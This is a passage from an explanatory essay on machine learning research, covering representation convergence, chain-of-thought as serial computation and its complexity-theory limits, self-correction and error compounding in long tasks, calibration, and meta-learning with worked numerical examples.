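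Later work has supported and narrowed the claim. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and says it extends to the human brain, but notes that researchers disagree about what the representations are converging to.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it, because larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. They corrected for this by shuffling the data so that items no longer matched and using the resulting scores as a baseline. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), measures of overall similarity largely stopped rising with model size after this correction. Agreement between models about which items were close neighbors still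 increased, but agreement about how far apart those neighbors were did not.

Agreement about neighbors is a fairly weak condition. If one model places three items at 0, 1 and 10 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 100, every item has the same nearest neighbor in both, though the distances are very different. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank criteria for agreement from weak to strong in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They conclude that the original hypothesis is a claim about the strongest kind of agreement, but that its evidence comes from a measure near the weak end.

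Even strong agreement between models wouldn't prove that the world causes it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits a more modest explanation, in which models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. People also choose what to photograph and write about, so a vision model and a language model could both learn the concept of a tree from those choices. A better test would compare learners trained on data that people didn't select.

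Liu and colleagues' orbit experiments come closer to this because their data came from simulated physics. The results count against a simple version of Wentworth's hypothesis. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force are both useful abstractions of the same motion, and which one the network formed depended on how much of the past it could use.

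## Chain of thought as step-by-step computation

The Tiny Recursive Model gets a lot of computation out of two layers by applying them repeatedly. A language model can get a similar effect by writing. It produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs all its layers again to produce the next. A chain of thought therefore makes longer computations possible, even if it reads like a commentary on the model's work.

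### Why a single pass runs out of steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, perhaps 80 in a large model. Each layer processes every position in the text at once, using only the output of the layer below. So if an 80-layer model answers immediately, its answer can depend on at most 80 layers of computation in sequence. A longer text gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers.

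Suppose five cups, labeled A to E, stand in a row, and someone reads out a long list of swaps. It begins like this:

| Positions swapped | Order afterward |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 5 | B E A D C |
| 1 and 4 | D E A B C |

The model can't just count how often each swap occurs, because the order of the swaps matters. Doing the first two swaps in the opposite order would give E A C D B instead of B E C D A.

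Instead of going through the list one swap at a time, the model could work out the combined effect of each pair of neighboring swaps, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds grows with the list while the number of layers is fixed, so the model will fail on a long enough list unless there is a shortcut that nobody has found.

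Writing out the order after each swap removes the problem, because the model only has to apply one swap to the previous line to produce the next. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform 80,000 layers of computation in sequence. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes writing down a result as resetting its depth to zero, since the model can read it back at the first layer.

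### What written steps add

Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from its input to its output. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results. The main classes of problem, each of which contains the one before it, are:

- AC0, which circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. A gate can take any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow polynomially with the length of the input (as its square or cube, for example).
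- TC0, which adds gates that output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These let a circuit count, add and multiply.
- NC1, in which gates take at most two inputs but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, like the rounds of combining swaps.
- P, which covers everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This is the usual definition of an efficient computation.

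Under assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. The cup problem is one of the hardest in NC1, as David Barrington proved in 1986, so a fixed-depth solution to it would give one for every problem in NC1. Most theorists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta list even the question of whether TC0 equals P as open. (Five is the smallest number of cups that causes this difficulty. Fixed-depth circuits can handle four.)

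Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, found the same limit in two school exercises, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the answers directly only if its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A transformer that writes out the steps can solve both at constant size, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. To evaluate (7 + 5) ÷ (6 + 4 × 3 − 2 × 7), for example, it writes 12 ÷ (6 + 4 × 3 − 2 × 7), then does one operation per line until it reaches 3.

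Another result, from Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu, doesn't depend on this unproved assumption. They studied tasks that chain together more steps than the transformer has layers. According to *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), they found that such tasks are exponentially harder for the transformer, and that a chain of thought can make them exponentially easier.

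What a transformer can solve depends on how many steps it writes for an input of length n:

| Steps written | Example for n = 1,000 | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | 1,000 | Any task with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups, and some others |
| Any polynomial in n | 1,000,000 (for n²) | Exactly the problems in P |

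A very short chain adds little because a circuit can check every possible version of it at once. Ten yes-or-no tokens have 1,024 possible combinations, while 1,000 such tokens have about 10^301.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved the result about P by designing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer never writes out the whole tape, so to find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up the past moves, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and retrieves what the machine wrote there.

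### What the proofs assume

A number with unlimited digits could store unlimited information, so these proofs restrict precision. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text length, or roughly 20 bits for a million tokens. Li and colleagues allow only a fixed number of bits, which is closer to how real hardware works. Without written steps, a transformer with this restriction can solve only problems in AC0, so it can't determine whether a long string contains an even number of 1s.

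Earlier proofs of the TC0 limit assumed that a sum is rounded only at the end, but real hardware rounds after every addition. Li and colleagues showed that the limit still holds with this repeated rounding for fixed-point numbers, but left the question open for the floating-point numbers that most models use.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealized form of attention that averages the best matches and ignores everything else. It also normalizes values in a slightly nonstandard way. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) removed the idealized attention and proved that transformers with the softmax attention that real models use can run any program if they can write enough steps.

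The proofs also differ in whether a single transformer must handle every input length, a condition related to what theorists call uniformity. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof uses one transformer for all lengths, while Li and colleagues allow a different one for each length and store the circuit it imitates in its position encodings. The transformer writes one token for each gate, so a circuit with a million gates needs a million stored instructions. The construction proves that the transformer can carry out the computation, but the instructions could take up far more space than the procedure for following them.

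The limits in these theorems apply to inputs that can grow without bound, so they don't predict the length at which a particular model will fail. An 80-layer model may well handle 1,000 swaps in one pass, since combining them in pairs takes only ten rounds. A polynomial number of steps can also be impractical. If a problem of length 10,000 needs n³ steps, the model has to write a trillion tokens, while Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as an example of how many tokens a real model can take in. Summarizing the chain can help. With the cups, the model can discard every line except the last. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) covers summarized chains.

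### Whether training finds the computation

The theorems prove that a transformer with written steps can express any efficient computation, but not that training will find the right one, or that a model that has learned many such computations can reason well in general. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their constructions don't show that transformers can learn to use written steps effectively.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem in which each instruction could rearrange all five items. Some learned to write out the order after each instruction and read it back. Others received the same intermediate orders as extra training targets but couldn't read their own answers back. This second group mostly stayed at about 20 percent accuracy, the same as guessing among five options, while the first group solved the task well. Both groups had learned from the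 same intermediate orders, so the advantage came from reading them back.

Written steps help less when the order of the inputs doesn't matter. In another experiment, the task was to add up a list of numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 7. Shallow transformers could do this fairly well without written steps on lists of moderate length, although written steps still helped a lot on longer lists.

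In tests by Feng and colleagues, transformers that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60 percent on arithmetic, equations and two standard programming problems. Transformers trained on enough worked examples learned to write complete solutions, and could also solve problems longer than those in training. But in both sets of experiments, the researchers already knew a correct method and wrote the training chains. The results are good evidence that transformers can learn a procedure from demonstrations, but weaker evidence that they can discover one.

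Reasoning models have to discover more of the useful steps themselves, because reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer. GPT-5 multiplied far more accurately when it could reason at length, so these models have clearly found useful ways to write steps. Whether such chains count as reasoning is still disputed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that researchers at Apple described a "complete accuracy collapse" on puzzles, while other reasoning models performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of Apple's puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, whose solutions eventually become too long for a model to write out, even if it knows the method.

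The amount of text doesn't make the difference in the cup problem. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues had a language model write a row of dots in place of its reasoning, and it did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues' explanation is that dots don't record any results for the model to read back. But in 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that dots can help small transformers trained to use them on problems such as finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Each dot gives the model another position at which to compute, so it can check more combinations in parallel. This helps with problems that have many independent parts, but it doesn't let the model do more steps in sequence, and the transformers needed special training to learn it.

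### Turing-completeness as a threshold

A system is Turing-complete if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness to support the view that it is all-or-nothing. He says people with pen and paper can model any system that can be modeled, and that nobody has yet found anything in the universe that people couldn't model in principle. He also thinks an agent needs this ability to cope with a world larger than its own mind, because it can't work out from the concepts that work in chemistry which ones it will need in geopolitics.

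A commenter objected that very simple systems are Turing-complete. One is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbors, so the whole rule is a table with eight entries. In principle it can run a chess engine, but somebody has to find the starting row that makes it do so. Programmers call systems like this Turing tarpits because they can run any program in principle but are hard to use for anything useful.

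Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, show that language models with random weights can simulate any algorithm when they feed their output back in. They argue that training makes a model easier to program, so that a request in ordinary English can get it to run the right computation. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) finds that transformers can do arithmetic and recall accurately without writing steps, even when most of their weights are left random and only the layers that translate between tokens and the network's internal values are trained.

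Ruthenis accepts that the threshold for Turing-completeness is low, but argues that general intelligence also requires a planning algorithm that can use any new concept the system forms, without trial and error. He expects that someone who had forgotten tic-tac-toe, heard the rules again and had an hour to think would quickly see, from the rules alone, that the center square is valuable. He thinks researchers couldn't just write down such an algorithm last century because it is useful only with a rich world model and many heuristics to work on.

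This reply is reasonable, but it abandons much of the analogy. A planner may either accept every new concept or not, but it can plan with those concepts more or less well. Another commenter, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, agrees that universality is all-or-nothing but expects the heuristics behind it to improve fairly continuously.

Results from recent models support the objection. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could write long chains of thought, yet they made almost no progress in the ARC-AGI-3 games that GPT-6 Astra handled well a few months later. The ability to carry out arbitrary computations was not what separated the earlier models from GPT-6 Astra, though some other threshold may have.

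### Reasoning without words

A model can also lengthen a computation without writing text. A looped transformer applies the same layers several times before it produces a token, as the Tiny Recursive Model does before it produces an answer. For the cup swaps, looping could be much faster than writing, because ten rounds of combining swaps in pairs can replace 1,000 written lines. The model needs more loops as the list of swaps gets longer.

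A model can also feed its internal values back in without turning them into words. These values can hold much more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 internal values at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. The extra capacity doesn't help with the cups, since five cups have only 120 possible orders and a single token can identify any of them. It might help a model that needs to keep track of several possible solutions.

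In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a version of GPT-2 to reason this way and called the method Coconut. On a logic task that required searching through many connected statements, it scored 97 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for written steps. It did worse on grade-school math problems, scoring 34 percent against 43. These results show that the method can work, but GPT-2 is very small by current standards, so they are weak evidence of how the method would compare in a frontier model.

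Words also have advantages. People can read them, though a written chain isn't always an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Converting internal values to a token also discards small numerical errors that might otherwise build up over a long computation. Such errors built up when Liu and colleagues' network predicted orbits from its own earlier predictions.

### Chains that help another model

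Writing the steps in words also lets a different model continue the reasoning. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave chains from three open reasoning models to four weaker ones. The weakest of the four solved 16 percent of a set of competition math problems by itself, while the models that wrote the chains solved 70 to 84 percent. With a complete chain, the weaker models scored within 0.2 percentage points of the model that wrote it, on average. The gap was 0.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge-heavy multiple-choice questions, and 3.6 points on the ZebraLogic puzzles.

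A complete chain usually contains the answer, so the weaker models might have copied it. To test this, the researchers cut each chain into ten parts and supplied longer and longer beginnings. When the weaker models had to answer a math problem immediately, they were mostly copying, since 94.5 percent of their first correct answers came only once the chain had stated the answer.

When the weaker models could continue the reasoning, 88 percent of their first correct answers came before the chain had stated the answer. Their own ability explains part of this, since they could solve 16 to 46 percent of the math problems without help. The ZebraLogic results are stronger evidence that an unfinished chain is useful, because three of the four models solved fewer than a quarter of those puzzles alone. When they could continue reasoning, they first got a puzzle right after seeing an average of 38 percent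 of the parts of its answer, compared with 83 percent when they had to answer immediately.

On MMLU-Pro, the weaker models' prior knowledge mattered more. Even when they had to answer immediately, 64 percent of their first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the chain. A partial chain can therefore give another model useful results, but that model still needs enough skill or knowledge to finish the problem. Four of the seven models came from the Qwen3 family, so chains may transfer less well between less similar models.

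### What goes into the workspace

A model can use a chain of thought as a workspace in any domain. The procedure is short (write a token, add it to the text, run the model again) and is the same whether the text describes cups, chemical reactions or clauses in a contract. The model still has to learn what to write in each reasoning step and how to get from one step to the next.

For the cups, the model needs to know that the current order is enough and that it can forget how the cups got there. In chess, recording only where the pieces are isn't enough. A player can't castle if the king has moved earlier in the game, even if it has since returned to its starting square, so the model also has to record whether the king has moved. The model can't learn this rule from the workspace itself, and without the rule it can write out many steps and still choose an illegal move. An error in one line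 also carries into later steps unless the model goes back and checks that line.

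## Noticing and correcting one's own errors

Because small error rates compound, a system that gets 99 percent of steps right completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. If it also catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. Self-correction could therefore help with long tasks in any subject.

The gain is also large when measured in task length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gives a formula for the number of steps H that a system can complete with probability s if it gets each step right with probability p:

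H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A system with 99 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent extends that to 693 steps.

These figures assume that every step is equally likely to go wrong, whatever happened before it, but real errors tend to cluster. A model that gets every step right on 98 percent of tasks, and half the steps wrong on the rest, also averages 99 percent per step, but it completes 98 percent of its tasks. Clustering can also make errors harder to correct, because a model that has misunderstood a problem may misunderstand it again when it checks its work.

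The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If the system repairs nine in ten errors but spoils one in 100 correct steps, its success rate on the 100-step task is about 33 percent, which is worse than if it had never checked. The more accurate a system is, the fewer correct steps it can spoil before checking does more harm than good. At the same repair rate, the limit is about one correct step in 110 for a system that gets 99 percent of steps right, and three in ten for one that gets 75 percent right.

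### The parts of self-correction

Self-correction has at least five parts: estimating confidence, detecting an error, locating it, choosing a repair and deciding when to stop. Suppose a shopper adds up a month of grocery receipts and gets $4,310. She isn't confident in the total because she typed quickly, and she concludes that it is wrong because it is far too high for groceries. She finds that she entered $40 as $4,000, corrects it and adds the column again. She stops when the total matches her bank statement.

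A model can be good at some of these abilities and bad at others. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models in which detecting more errors didn't mean correcting more of them. GPT-3.5, which got 66 percent of answers right, corrected 26.8 percent of its errors. The strongest model got 94 percent right but corrected only 16.7 percent of its errors, probably because the few mistakes it made were the hard ones.

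Errors are especially hard to locate in long records. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models could judge the steps taken by AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. On the longest quarter of the records, the models' ability to find the first error fell more than their ability to judge individual steps. Models also marked correct steps as wrong because of rules they had imagined.

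### Asking a model to check its answer

Several early studies reported that language models improved their answers when asked to review them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that these gains depended on outside help. They had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the process stopped as soon as the answer was right, as in the earlier studies. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

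| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds, no outside help | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column makes the models look better at self-correction than they were. Each commonsense question has five options, so someone who knew that the first choice was wrong could find the right answer half the time by making two random guesses among the other four. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to 87.9 percent, close to the 89.7 percent it achieved.

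Without outside help, the models couldn't tell which answers to change. On the math problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. GPT-4 started with 191 of 200 answers right, which left only 9 to correct, and finished with 178 right. Having copies of a model criticize each other's answers was also less accurate than taking a majority vote over the same number of answers (83.0 percent versus 88.2 percent, with nine answers for each method).

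These models are now very old. The results are good evidence that a model can solve problems without being able to reliably correct its own errors, but weak evidence about whether training can produce that ability.

### What reinforcement learning changed

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned to check its work without examples of how to do so. The company DeepSeek started with an ordinary language model and rewarded it for correct final answers and for using the required format. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also became much longer, and it checked its results and tried other approaches more often.

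During training, the model also suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. In a well-known example, it stops partway through solving an equation, writes that it is having an "aha moment", and starts again. But it then squares both sides, just as it did the first time, so the example is weak evidence that the model had found a mistake.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the original language model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but answers containing them were not necessarily more accurate. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened an existing habit. Accuracy rose considerably, but counting the word "wait" is a poor measure of self-correction.

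If reinforcement learning strengthens existing habits, a model without them should gain less from it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found this when they gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on the number game Countdown. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama only about 30. Before training, Qwen already showed more of four habits:

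- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that isn't working (much as best-first search returns to its list after a dead end)
- subgoal setting, or dividing a problem into smaller ones
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama on worked examples that contained them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did about as well as Qwen. When the examples were the same length but had meaningless filler in place of reasoning, Llama scored 30 to 35 percent, so longer answers alone weren't enough.

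Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well as examples with right ones, provided they showed the same habits. Llama only needed to start out making the kinds of attempt that could succeed, because reinforcement learning would then reward the ones that did.

Llama could also acquire the habits outside the game. Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on rewritten math documents that contained many examples of the habits, and it again improved about as much as Qwen. Documents with few examples didn't have this effect. The habits therefore seem fairly general, but the researchers tested Llama only on Countdown, where checking an answer takes a little arithmetic and a failed attempt carries no penalty. When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened the other two. The researchers expect other tasks to favor different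 habits.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the independence assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant 99 percent accuracy per step, it would have had an 86 percent chance.

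The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurately models performed the 100th turn, even though adding the right number to a wrong total counted as correct. Larger models were more accurate with long error-free records, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. One likely explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and a text full of mistakes usually continues with more of them.

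Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But their chains of thought never referred back to those answers. They seem to have avoided new errors by ignoring the old ones rather than noticing and repairing them, so a wrong total would still make the final answer wrong.

GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single response and be right at least 80 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would make about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. This is strong evidence that models can carry out a simple procedure reliably, though the procedure was given to them and never changed.

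In more realistic work, later steps build on earlier results, so an agent can't ignore them. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data analyses. Depending on the model, between 52 percent (GPT-5.4) and 69 percent (Kimi-K2.6) of failures came from problems specific to long tasks. The most common was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong earlier result. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an error as small as a missing filter can carry through to later steps, and notes that agents often patch the latest output when they should recheck their assumptions.

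Correcting a mistake also depends on planning, since an agent that has found one still needs another route to its goal. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports tests in which agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early mistake, while agents that looked ahead consistently did.

Newer models still do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write programs for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, and Claude Fable 5.1's score also fell more gradually when it used a similar tool. Such tools let a model run its program and see the result, which probably explains part of the difference.

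Overall scores on long tasks don't show how much of a model's success comes from self-correction. The research group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that this measure counts any recovery during the run, so an agent can improve its score by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them. It recommends recording both the errors an agent repairs and the correct answers it spoils.

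### Confidence in different subjects

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. If calibration were a single general skill, a system that learned it in one subject should have it in others. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. On new kinds of question, the predictions were still partly successful but less well calibrated.

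Psychologists have studied the same issue in people. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) gave 181 young adults four tasks: remembering pairs of words, answering general-knowledge questions, judging which of two circles contained more dots, and doing a short mental exercise with letters and numbers. Participants rated their confidence after each answer. The researchers measured how well these ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones, adjusting for each person's skill at the task.

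People who judged their own answers well on one task tended to do so on the others, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.69. Even at the highest correlation, skill on one task accounts for only about half of the variation in skill on another. These figures also depend on a statistical model that pools information across participants. When the researchers calculated each person's score separately, the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.25.

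The lower figures may partly reflect noise, since each task had only 40 questions. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* found low reliability on retesting for measures that adjust for task performance, which can hide real correlations. Task format may also matter. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* (Lee, Ruby and colleagues, 2018) suggests that two earlier studies disagreed because only one used the same kind of question for vision and memory.

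Training could provide better evidence of a shared skill. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter and colleagues gave people feedback on their confidence over eight sessions of a visual task, and their confidence judgments also improved on an untrained memory task. But in 2022 Martin Rouy and colleagues corrected two problems with the design and found moderate evidence that the training had no effect. People probably do have some general ability to judge their own answers, but they seem to rely on it only partly in any one subject.

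### What the check compares against

The procedure "check, then go back" is short and the same in every subject, but a check needs a standard of correctness. In Countdown, the standard is the target number. The shopper relied partly on her knowledge of what groceries cost, which would not help her check a chemical formula.

Self-correction is most promising where recognizing a right answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this generation-verification gap in *Mind the Gap*. They had a model answer each question 128 times and rate every answer, then kept only the highly rated ones. They defined the gap as the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of the full set.

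On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, 8.8 percent of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's answers were right, compared with about 26 percent of the answers it approved when checking its own work. The smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing from checking, even though it only requires confirming that the given numbers are unchanged and that no number repeats in a row, column or box. A short, exact standard is therefore not enough if the model can't apply it reliably.

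A model can also learn to check solutions without learning to find them. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that models learned to accurately recognize routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start, without being able to produce such routes.

Song and colleagues found that models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers to trivia questions. The largest Qwen2 model got 41 percent of its answers right, and selecting the ones it approved changed this by less than one percentage point. The answer to a trivia question usually can't be worked out by reasoning, so a model that doesn't know it has little to check its guess against.

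Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, did find a gap for facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80 percent of the right ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. This is probably compatible with Song and colleagues' result, because they had models judge their own answers, while here the researchers supplied the scores. A model that misremembers a score is likely to approve the same wrong score when it checks its answer. Similarly, *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognizing errors from other sources.

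Checking also gets worse on unfamiliar subjects. For facts that rarely appear in text, such as old lottery numbers, the models in Davidson and colleagues' study could neither give the answer nor reliably judge a proposed one, and more reasoning made no meaningful difference. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano, declined to answer most questions about such facts, but this caution didn't carry over to checking. When the researchers proposed an answer to the same kind of question, the model judged it instead of declining.

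Sometimes the evidence needed to identify an error isn't available yet. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models on decisions whose consequences appear only later in a long project. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning effort lowered one GPT-5.6 model's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised another's by 2.2. Both models reasoned longest about the decisions they most often got wrong, so they may have recognized which ones were hard, but the evidence that would have settled those decisions came only from later work.

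## Learning how to learn

Much of the dispute over a core is about how fast a system learns a new skill and how much data it needs. Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, is a way to improve both. It uses two nested loops. The inner loop learns one task, such as telling two kinds of mushroom apart after seeing a few photographs. The outer loop repeats this on many tasks and adjusts the learner so that the inner loop gets better results from the same amount of data.

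### Learning where to start

The outer loop can leave the learning method alone and change only the weights that learning starts from. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a method of this kind called MAML. Its inner loop takes one or more steps of gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, using a few examples of task i:

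θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here θ is the starting weights, Lᵢ is the error on the task, ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α is the size of the step. The outer loop then changes the starting weights to reduce the error that remains after the inner step, added up over the tasks:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

Suppose a network has a single weight θ and two tasks. Its error is θ² on task A and 4(θ − 10)² on task B, so the best weight is 0 for A and 10 for B. The weight with the lowest combined error is 8. But with a step size of α = 0.1, one inner step covers 20 percent of the distance to the best weight on task A and 80 percent on task B. MAML therefore converges to a starting weight of 2, close to the best weight for the task that the network learns slowly. Before any learning, the combined error is 260 at 2 and 80 at 8. After one step on each task separately, it is 12.8 when starting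 from 2 and 41.6 when starting from 8.

The same two-line procedure worked for image classification, regression and reinforcement learning, but Finn and colleagues had to learn separate starting weights for each kind of task. Those weights take up as much space as the network itself.

### Learning without changing the weights

A network can also learn a task through its internal activity while its weights stay fixed. Researchers first did this with recurrent networks, which keep a running memory of what they have read. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe the training as four repeated steps:

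1. Clear the network's memory.
2. Pick a task at random.
3. Show the network data from the task and have it predict each item before seeing it.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce its prediction errors.

After training, the network can hold what it learns about a new task only in its activity. In a transformer, this is in-context learning. Genewein and colleagues regard language models as implicitly meta-trained because their training text comes from many different sources.

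Such a learner's assumptions depend on its training tasks. Suppose one network is trained to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias, all equally common, and another is trained only on coins that land heads 90 percent or 10 percent of the time. Both are then given three heads and a tail. For the first network, the best estimate of the probability that the next toss is heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which is 4/6, or about 0.67.

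For the second network, there are only two kinds of coin. A 90 percent coin produces this sequence with probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729, and a 10 percent coin with probability 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009. The 90 percent coin is 81 times as likely, so the network should give heads a probability of (81 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1)/82, or about 0.89.

| Tosses seen | Trained on every bias | Trained on 90 and 10 percent |
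|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 501 heads, 499 tails | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Both networks have learned to learn. If the coin is one of the two kinds, the second network's assumptions help it get close to the right answer within a few tosses. But the coin in the last row is almost certainly close to fair, and the second network still predicts heads with a probability of 0.89. It never saw a fair coin in training, so its prediction depends only on there being two more heads than tails.

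These are the predictions of an ideal learner, but trained networks can come close. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why this kind of training pushes a network toward the best possible predictions for its training tasks. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compares trained agents with ideal ones on small prediction and gambling problems. The two behaved alike, and their computational structures were similar enough that one could approximately simulate the other.

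A prompt can't always correct a wrong assumption learned in training. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins of every bias, then tried to adapt them by adding a short prefix before the tosses. The best kind of prefix, made of numbers that didn't correspond to any real token, gave optimal predictions for a coin with a 20 percent chance of heads. No prefix did this when the chance could be either 20 or 80 percent, though changing the weights did. Extra tosses can make the network more certain that the bias is near one value, but they can't limit the possibilities to exactly 20 and 80 percent.

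### How many tasks it takes

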